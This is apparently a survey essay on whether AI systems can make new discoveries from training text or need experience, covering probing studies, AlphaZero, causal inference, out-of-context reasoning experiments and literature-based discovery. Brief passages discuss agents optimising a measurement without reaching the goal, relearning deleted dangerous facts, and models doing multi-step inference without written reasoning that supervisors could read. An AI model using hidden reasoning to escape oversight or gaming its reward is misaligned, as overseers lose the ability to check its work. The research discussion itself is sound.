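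Changing the prompt may not help. A user could present the text as a page from a 2050 textbook, but on today's internet such a page comes from a story or a discussion about prompting language models. Teaching the model to follow instructions changes whose answers it predicts. If the examples used to teach it show a helpful assistant with ordinary human knowledge, that assistant would reply that alignment is a difficult problem with no agreed solution.

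This example assumes that the model already contains the solution, so taken literally it is about the model's output. Millidge thinks that language models probably contain many discoveries that nobody has extracted. He expects extracting them to be hard, and a prompt specific enough to produce a discovery might need almost as much information as deriving it.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chess model represents more than its moves reveal. The model, Maia-2, predicts the moves of human players at a given rating, including their mistakes. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which it blunders when the rating is low and finds the best move when the rating is high. Simple probes of its internal activity detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy, and the accuracy hardly varied with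 the rating. So Maia-2 still represented threats when it predicted beginners' moves that overlooked them.

The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a move. In the lowest band of ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer had trained only on the model's internal states at the highest rating. However, they trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers did poorly on positions where a different concept mattered. The researchers had also selected positions that the model could already solve at some rating.

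Another chess study suggests that imitating a weaker player changes more than the last step. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) fixed the weights of a newer model, Maia-3, and varied only the requested skill level. At higher levels, the model relied more on its deeper attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the board. A model imitating a beginner may therefore detect the threat but do only part of the computation needed to find the best reply. In that case, the model could compute the better move but would not already have it in full.

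Language models show a similar gap between what they encode and what they output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and measured knowledge by how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. A classifier that used the models' internal states ranked answers better than any score based on their output probabilities. The average improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add that answer to the list being ranked, which nobody could do for an unsolved problem.

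*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) comes closer to Millidge's point about the conventions of text, because its model had learned only to predict classical Chinese. The model's internal probabilities distinguished real historical events from invented ones, which were much harder for it to predict. Yet it used more expressions of doubt when answering questions it knew the answers to, because classical authors use such expressions as a matter of style.

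This evidence suggests that Millidge is right about what predictors tend to output, and that a model's failure to output an answer is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. But people already know the moves and facts in these experiments, so the experiments cannot show that models also contain knowledge that people lack.

Millidge's objection also applies to knowledge. Pretraining rewards knowledge only where it improves the prediction of some text, so it does not directly reward learning a solution to alignment that would make no text in the corpus easier to predict. If doctors already prescribe a drug, thousands of case reports and patients' posts may contain traces of an unnoticed side effect, and a model that has learned of the effect will predict those texts better. No such texts exist for a compound that nobody has ever taken, so a model could know of its side effect only as a by-product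 of the chemistry and biology it learned in order to predict other texts.

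## The case that new discovery needs experience no corpus contains

If nobody has ever taken a compound, somebody will probably have to take it to find out its side effects. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about new discoveries in general, and conclude that AI systems should learn mainly from experience, meaning data a system produces by acting in an environment and observing what happens.

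### What human data leaves out

Part of their argument is that most of the data good enough to improve a strong model has already gone into training or soon will, and that progress from imitation alone was slowing by 2025. Models can write more text, but any fixed method for producing it stops helping once the model improves beyond what it can teach. A system that learns from its own attempts can move on to harder problems as it improves, so its data improves too. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software.

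A shortage of new text is a reason to expect less from further pretraining, but it doesn't show that the remaining answers need new observations. The existing text may still imply answers that no one has worked out.

Silver and Sutton also worry that imitation passes on mistakes. A model that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by testing them against the world, and a system that cannot do this would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Silver makes the same point in an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, by imagining a language model in a society that believes the Earth is flat. Without access to the world, he says, the model would remain a flat-earther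 even if it kept improving its own code.

The flat-Earth example is less clear than it looks, because people who believed in a flat Earth could still have written down that ships disappear hull first, that travellers going south see new stars, and that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always round. A model that represented a round Earth would predict such records better, though, as Millidge's objection implies, it might still write that the Earth is flat. Scientists have made some discoveries from existing records, as when Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations to work out that planets move in ellipses. Other discoveries needed new observations. Nobody in 1800 could have learned of radioactivity by reading, because nobody had yet detected it.

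The part of the argument that matters most to supervisors is about rewards. An expert who scores a model's advice, or picks the better of two answers, usually does so before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement". An example of the problem comes from 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be a key to its victory. Kahn (2026) points out in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that human raters might have marked such a move down, and a program trained on their ratings would have learned to avoid it.

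Silver and Sutton overstate the case when they write that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models beat their supervisors, although pretraining had probably prepared the students for the task. Move 37 isn't an argument against starting from human data either, because AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. It could surpass those experts because self-play rewarded winning, regardless of what anyone thought of the moves.

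### Rewards taken from consequences

Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, signals that come from the environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor's on exam results, and a climate agent's on measured carbon dioxide. People can supply grounded rewards too, as long as they report a consequence. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, which is better evidence about the recipe than the opinion of an expert who has only read it.

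No single measurement captures everything that users want, so the proposal has two levels. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a reward by choosing and combining measurements, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent then learns by trial and error to increase this reward, while feedback on the user's satisfaction adjusts the network that computes it. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a great deal of learning that involves no human judgement.

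An agent may improve the measurement without achieving the goal. Beta blockers, for example, lower a person's resting heart rate without making them any fitter. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward step by step, though they concede that this guarantees nothing. Such corrections should work well for cakes, but would work badly for a drug that does its harm after twenty years, or for a change to a computer system that its users cannot understand. With grounded rewards, supervisors don't have to predict whether an action will turn out well, but they still have to recognise whether it did.

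### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is the best evidence that a program can surpass human knowledge without human examples. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They gave it the rules of each game but no human games or advice on strategy, and its neural network started with random weights.

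For any position s, the network produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Before each move, the program looks ahead by simulating many continuations. It favours moves that the network considers probable and promising, and also ones it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π.
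2. The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights θ so that v comes closer to the actual result and p comes closer to π.

The quantity that the third step makes small is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves and the last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives a certain move a probability of 10%, but the lookahead finds that it leads to good positions and spends 60% of its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability for that move towards 60%. Next time, the lookahead starts from a better guess and can spend its effort on what comes afterwards. Looking ahead usually gives better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network has something better to imitate even though no stronger player is available.

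AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the networks. It overtook the world-champion chess program Stockfish after four hours, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol at Go after eight. In 100-game matches, the fully trained program beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that had learned without human games, by 60 wins to 40.

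AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it did not win by searching more positions. During training, it independently discovered the 12 openings that people play most often. Silver and Sutton say it also found fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play, and other researchers have extracted chess concepts from it that people could learn.

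### From games to the world

AlphaZero shows that superhuman ability does not require human examples. It is weaker evidence that discovery requires observing the world, because AlphaZero never observed it. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, so superhuman play can be derived from the few pages of text that state them. AlphaZero's experience all took place inside computers and was, in effect, a very long computation from those pages. This supports Silver and Sutton's view of new theorems, where a proof checker can do what the rules do in chess, but not of technologies that depend on how an untested material behaves.

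Games are also unusually convenient because their rules are known exactly, a computer can play them very quickly, and each game ends with an undisputed result. A player that competes against itself always has an opponent of the right strength. Even then, AlphaZero's knowledge was narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well (see the textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026). Silver and Sutton themselves write that reinforcement learning agents of this kind did not make the leap from simulators to open-ended real-world problems. Language models achieved that breadth by learning from human data.

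Experience of the physical world is also much slower to collect. A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day would need about 270 years to match AlphaProof's 100 million proofs. Silver and Sutton see this partly as an advantage, because a new drug still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, and such delays could slow AI's self-improvement. The delays would give supervisors more time to examine each result.

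### Why observation may not settle causes

Some questions about cause and effect remain open however many observations anyone collects. Suppose a survey of 100 people finds that half of them exercise and half sleep well, in these combinations:

| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 40 | 10 |
| Do not exercise | 10 | 40 |

Suppose half of people exercise, half sleep well, and 80% do both or neither. Perhaps exercise improves sleep. Half of people exercise and 80% of them sleep well, so the share who do both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Or perhaps sleeping well gives people more energy for exercise. Half of people sleep well and 80% of them exercise, so the share is again 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other three combinations match as well. Any survey result is therefore equally likely under both explanations, so even a survey of a million people would not help decide between them.

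The explanations differ only about what would happen if somebody intervened. Write do(X = 1) for making a person exercise who might not otherwise have done so. Then

- if X causes Y, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8
- if Y causes X, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

In the second case, the exercise comes too late to affect how the person slept. The figure is also 0.5 if exercise and sleep don't affect each other and something else, such as a less stressful job, causes both. A small experiment can test whether exercise improves sleep, which the large survey cannot. If researchers pick 20 people at random and have them exercise, they should expect about 16 good sleepers if exercise is the cause and about 10 if it is not. If exercise has no effect, 16 or more good sleepers would occur in fewer than 1% of such experiments.

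Sometimes observation does rule out an explanation. Suppose the survey also shows that people on noisy streets sleep worse but exercise as much as everyone else. If good sleep led people to exercise, noise should reduce exercise by spoiling their sleep. Since it doesn't, good sleep is probably not the cause, although something else might still cause both good sleep and exercise. This reasoning requires data on the right additional variable, in this case noise, and assumes that no other influence cancels the noise's effect.

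Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, argues from problems like this that a system fitted only to observed data can learn associations but cannot reason about actions or experiments. If he is right, pretraining cannot overcome this limit, however much text it uses.

### Learning to experiment by reading

But a corpus contains reports of experiments as well as observational data. If someone has published a randomised trial of exercise and sleep, a model can learn the result by reading it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that the data from an experiment are still experimental when the reader did not run it. They also asked whether a system could learn from such records how to run its own new experiments.

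In the first test, five variables, A to E, influenced each other in a pattern that changed every round. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects on the others, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert's actions. In these records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in rounds where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered this influence and used it to achieve nearly the best possible score. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those that simple rules or correlations would produce. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network correctly experimented on combinations of variables it had never seen the expert test.

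The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. In each puzzle, one object earns a reward because it is unique in colour, shape or texture, and the player has to find out which feature counts. The player can change an object to make it unique in one respect and see whether choosing it earns the reward. Chinchilla saw four worked examples in which only two of the three features counted, then faced a puzzle where the third one did. It could solve such puzzles only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

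These are small artificial problems with few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can still be much more effective. Their results refute the claim that passive data can teach nothing about how to discover causes. The network learned from records how to find the answer, but it still needed the experience of running its own experiments, because watching the variables was not enough. Similarly, a pretrained model might have learned how to test a new compound without knowing what the result will be.

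So one can accept that some discoveries need new observations and still reject Silver and Sutton's larger conclusion. A system could learn much from text, including how to experiment, and turn to experience only for questions the text doesn't answer.

### The companies built on this view

Both men now run companies that aim to skip the first of these stages. Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup, in January 2026. WIRED reported in April that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that learns everything from its own experience. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. In a June announcement by Google Cloud (2026), which supplies its computing, the company said the superlearner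 should rediscover human inventions, including language and mathematics, and then go beyond them. The company had no product at that point, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

Silver plans to train agents in simulations to achieve goals and work with one another, but he has said little about what the simulations will contain. This raises the same difficulty as AlphaZero. Agents may discover valuable consequences of a simulation's rules that its developers did not foresee, just as gliders are not obvious from the rules of the Game of Life. But if the developers had to guess how a real protein behaves, an agent trained in the simulation would learn the consequences of their guess, not how the protein actually behaves.

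Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning. In 2026 he founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. The company starts from a distrust of simulations, which they explain in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of Silver's investors. Under what they call the big world hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it operates. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

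Oak Lab's first published research is about the more basic problem of telling which signals in raw experience predict what comes next and which are noise, as many are. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains that standard training methods attribute each error to all of a network's weights, so the network learns the noise too. The lab's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, learns to give credit only to signals that help with prediction, and in the lab's tests it found the real pattern where the standard method failed. The lab hopes to eventually build a trillion-parameter agent that never stops learning and needs only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. So far the lab has evidence of a better way to learn from noisy data, which is still far from making a scientific discovery.

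The strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still begin with pretraining on human text. Their developers then add reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about how much new ability that contributes. Rich Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. That claim has already failed in mathematics, where models that began from human text have proved theorems that had been open for decades, and software can check such proofs step by step. Sutton's argument is stronger for an untested compound, because no program can check whether a prediction of its side effects is right.

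## Experiments on facts inferred from scattered training documents

Researchers have mostly studied inference with made-up facts, because a correct prediction about an untested compound would not show whether the model had worked it out from the corpus, read it somewhere or guessed. They scatter hints about an invented fact across many training documents, none of which states it, and then test whether the model has inferred the fact.

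This ability is called out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the model's context (the prompt and whatever the model has written so far). The reasoning may happen during training, in which case the model already represents the answer, or only when someone asks.

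### The hidden city

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could still learn a dangerous fact that had been deleted from its training data, using any hints left in other documents.

Let z be a hidden value, such as the identity of a city. One process, φ_T, generates training documents that depend on z:

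d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

Another process, φ_E, generates questions, Q ~ φ_E(z), which look quite different from the documents and which a model can answer well only if it has learned z. The researchers fine-tune a model on the documents, then ask the questions without showing it any of them. They used five tasks:

| Task | Example of a hidden value | What a document shows | A later question |
|---|---|---|---|
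| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | Its distance from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | The results of flips | How likely is heads? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of functions | x − 1 and 3x, neither with a name | Three inputs and outputs of one of them | Which functions are in use? |
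| Parity learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | Whether X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? |

For the city task, the team chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a random five-digit code name. The documents gave distances and directions to known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not identify a city from a close neighbour. The team deliberately made the distances slightly wrong, which stopped the model from matching them with memorised figures. The team fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per city, with different code names and wordings for each copy.

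When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the models named the right city 56% of the time, although no training example had asked them to name a city. The models could also use this knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions about a typical local food, putting 57% probability on the right dish even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

To check that such scores were not luck, the team usually compared them with how often the models gave the same answers when asked about other code names. A model that always answered "Paris" would be right for one city in five, but its baseline would be just as high. The fine-tuned models beat their baselines on all five tasks.

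The team also tried putting up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason in writing. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The comparison favored fine-tuning, because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant documents and the team had picked the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning. Still, going from 10 documents to 200 barely helped. A model that can't find the city with 200 documents in its prompt is unlikely to find it by recalling distances when asked, so the fine-tuned models had probably identified the city during training.

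### Harder hidden values

The coin task shows how many observations a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were not very accurate at picking the right figure, but their weights held information about the coin even when their answers were wrong. Models trained on the 80% coin consistently put more probability on 80%. In 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all 8 with GPT-4, this was enough for the researchers to tell which coin a model had trained on.

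Results got worse as the hidden values became more complicated. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, and even additions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, but it did poorly on functions that both multiply and add. When it had to apply one learned function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%, even after training on such combinations of other functions. In the mixture task, models predicted the outputs almost perfectly but were poor at identifying which two functions produced them. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

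Much of science consists of finding explanations for observations, which philosophers call abduction. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether models can do this when they know the explanation only from training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross says only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then showed the models a few replies in one of the styles, as if the models had written them, and asked the models for their own name.

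Only GPT-4o inferred a name from the replies, and only for Pangolin, whose habit is probably the easiest to notice. After replies full of words that begin with vowels, GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl than before. Both models were better at describing the behaviour, but they could do that from the replies in the prompt, without remembering anything.

Part of the difficulty may lie in how a model encodes the facts it knows. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught eleven models arbitrary codes based on relations the models already knew. For example, they taught a model that Paris goes with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra, without stating the rule that all European places go with the crab and all Asian places with the zebra. They then tested whether the model would assign the crab to Munich. Across 70 relations, success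 depended less on how well a model could recite the original facts than on how easily a simple probe could read them from its internal activity before fine-tuning. The correlation between success and the probe's accuracy was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. So a model may be able to state every fact needed for an inference and still not make it.

Models that inferred more would not always be better. Experiments on five models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) suggest that sound and false inferences come from the same mechanism, which associates concepts whether or not they are related. Suppose several people in the training data live in Lyon, speak French and happen to own a parrot. On learning that someone else lives in Lyon, a model might infer that this person speaks French and owns a parrot. Anyone can see that only the first inference is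 reasonable, but on a superhuman task, supervisors might be unable to tell which inferences are sound.

### Combining two facts

In the city task, thousands of documents all point to the same answer. Many discoveries would require a model to connect two facts it learned separately, and this has proved harder. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied this with 693 invented pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question (here, where Russ's spouse was born) and its answer. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

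The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. One possible reason is that a network processes its input through layers in a fixed order, so it has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. The researchers made a model store the facts in the right order and, in a separate experiment, trained it to represent the spouse halfway through its layers. Neither change helped. The researchers suspect that when a model learns "Hay" as the answer to one question, it stores the name in a form that it can't use to look up the next fact. Writing the name down gets around this because the model can then read it like any other word.

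Llama 3 8B could combine the facts if both had been in the same training document. It could also sometimes connect an invented fact (a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala) with one from its original pretraining (Martin Odersky created Scala). It answered only about 20% of such questions correctly, although it knew roughly 65% of the pretraining facts.

The success with shared documents may not carry over to discovery, because people often put two facts in one document after noticing that they belong together, whereas the facts behind an undiscovered answer may never have appeared side by side. Even shared documents don't always help. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, taught models one invented person's birth year and the fact that a second person was born in the same year. The main model then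 gave the second person's birth year correctly 5% of the time, the same rate as guessing among 20 years. Placing the facts next to each other in training raised this only to 6%. When both facts were in the prompt, the model was right every time.

Models may also need more evidence than logic requires. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) taught two models new symbols. In one example, they told the models only that each symbol is smaller than the next, which is enough to determine the order of any two symbols. On questions about order, equality and inclusion, the models averaged 45%, which was not clearly better than guessing. With extra examples that were logically unnecessary, the models reached 65% and 60%.

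Fine-tuning might be an unfair test, because models learn most of what they know in pretraining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled the pretraining data in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Their models still failed to combine facts they recalled with 97% accuracy. Adding combined facts to the pretraining data helped the models answer new questions about the same people, but never about people whom the data had mentioned only in separate facts.

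Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a similar failure in a transformer, the standard kind of network for language models. They also tested three versions of a network that runs through its layers twice and passes the linking name to the second round as if it were a word in the text. Two of the versions answered the combined questions almost perfectly when they were trained only to predict the answers. But when they were trained to predict every token, as in ordinary pretraining, their accuracy rose and then declined.

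### Newer and larger models

Models do better at combining real facts from pretraining, and newer models are much better at it than older ones. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

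Both of the better models scored higher when the question was followed by the numbers 1 to 300. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more tokens over which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions. Greenblatt could not completely switch off this model's written reasoning, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

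Models are still much better at combining facts stated in the prompt than facts recalled from memory. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested three large open models, counting only questions for which a model knew every separate fact. Answering immediately from memory, the models got 37% to 64% of two-step questions right and at most 12% of four-step ones. When the prompt stated the facts, using invented names, they got every two-step question right and at least 94% of three-step ones.

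Larger models have this difficulty too. In another test, the prompt listed all the links in a random network of points. The three models could nearly always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that the ability appears late in pretraining. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question about birth years, even though the prompt stated all the facts. The largest runs began to show an advantage, but most of it disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

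Larger models can even be worse at inferring from a little new data. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued the pretraining of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on added facts about categories whose members share properties. Given the same data, larger models were less likely to extend a property to related cases. The paper suggests that larger models can memorise the facts so quickly that training does little to teach them the pattern. If so, scale may help most with facts that the corpus repeats often, while a new discovery could depend on measurements that only a few papers report.

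### How far the results reach

The hidden-city experiment shows that training can teach a model a fact that no document states. Making a scientific discovery is much harder. Each model already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. Picking one city out of 4,000 takes about 12 bits, and the model had 5,045 examples to get them from. Explaining a disease may require a mechanism that nobody has described, so the model would have to form the concept as well as find the evidence for it.

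The training data was also unusually helpful. Every document in the city task was about one of five hidden places, whereas a real corpus may have only a few relevant hints scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. Treutlein and colleagues expect such scattering to make inference harder, but say the greater variety of pretraining data could help.

Supervisors benefit when a model has to write its steps down, but Greenblatt's results suggest that newer models can increasingly do short inferences without writing the steps, in which case a supervisor reading the output would see only the conclusion.

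In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden answer and could make sure that the documents implied it. A harder test would be to train a model on ordinary scientific papers and ask it about results that nobody had published yet.

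## Predictions from the scientific literature that no author stated

Researchers have tried several versions of this harder test, but the idea behind it is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that libraries contain "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that anyone could draw from published papers but nobody has, because no one has read the right papers together.

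### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up, turning the skin white and numb. One group of papers reported that patients often have unusually viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and blood vessels that constrict too readily. Another group reported that fish oil reduces blood viscosity, platelet clumping and vessel constriction. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson put their findings together and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He later wrote in a letter to a journal that nobody had proposed this before.

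This approach is called literature-based discovery. Its basic pattern is that A affects B and B affects C, so A may affect C. Unlike the two facts that settle where Russ's spouse was born, these two links only suggest a conclusion. All the papers could be right and fish oil could still be useless, for example if viscous blood is a result of Raynaud's and not a cause. Finding the right pair of topics is also hard, because ten thousand medical topics make about 50 million pairs, and a great many of those share a link such as inflammation or blood pressure.

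Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil in a double-blind trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Swanson's letter quotes their early conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure" as support for the method. In the final results, fish oil delayed attacks in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, but not in those whose Raynaud's came with another illness. Swanson's reasoning gave no basis for predicting that difference, and with so few patients it may not be reliable. Swanson could derive the hypothesis from the literature, but finding out whether it was true required a trial.

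### Finding links from word statistics

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues automated the search, in *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature*. They trained a small network on 3.3 million abstracts to predict which words occur near each other. In the process, the network assigned each word a list of 200 numbers, called its embedding, and words that occur in similar surroundings ended up with similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is

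cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. The team ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. Some materials ranked high although no abstract had ever mentioned them together with thermoelectricity. They had got there through other words that thermoelectric materials tend to share.

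To test such predictions, the team trained further networks only on abstracts published before a certain year, then checked which materials researchers went on to study. The 50 highest-ranked materials were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. This shows that the networks could predict what researchers would study next, which is easier than predicting what works, since the researchers had been reading the same papers. The team's physical calculations suggested that its ten best current candidates would outperform the average known thermoelectric, though calculations are weaker evidence than measurements.

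### Recognising the real result

Language models can process whole descriptions of experiments, so researchers can prompt them directly about the results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a benchmark built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract, with the same background and methods but a different outcome. They might change "decreases" to "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions.

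The team used perplexity to measure how well the models predicted the text of each version, rather than asking them which was real. Perplexity is the exponential of the average pretraining penalty per token, and it is lower when a model predicts the text better. The test therefore uses a model for exactly what pretraining trained it to do. On average, the models gave the real abstract the lower perplexity 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 171 human experts chose correctly 63.4% of the time, or 66.2% when the team counted only the fifth of answers for which the experts reported the most expertise.

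Luo and colleagues made several checks for contamination, meaning that the models had already seen the answers:

- A passage that a model has memorised will hardly surprise it, even if an ordinary compression program can't shrink the passage much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not.
- The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated in draft before the models' training ended, than on later ones.
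- A small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out drafts and the test abstracts, also beat the experts.

Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation. But authors write an abstract after they know the result, and they may choose background that leads up to it. The models did much worse on BrainBench when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the rest of the abstract, which may have included hints that a scientist planning the experiment would not have. The experts saw any such hints too, but used them less well. The models don't need to read in the normal direction to find the information they use, since models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024).

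### Which of two ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) call BrainBench easy and set a task closer to the decisions researchers make. A model reads descriptions of two methods, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training, without the results, and predicts which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

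GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even when a program searched older papers for it. This is slightly better than it looks, because the team presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, it scored 77%.

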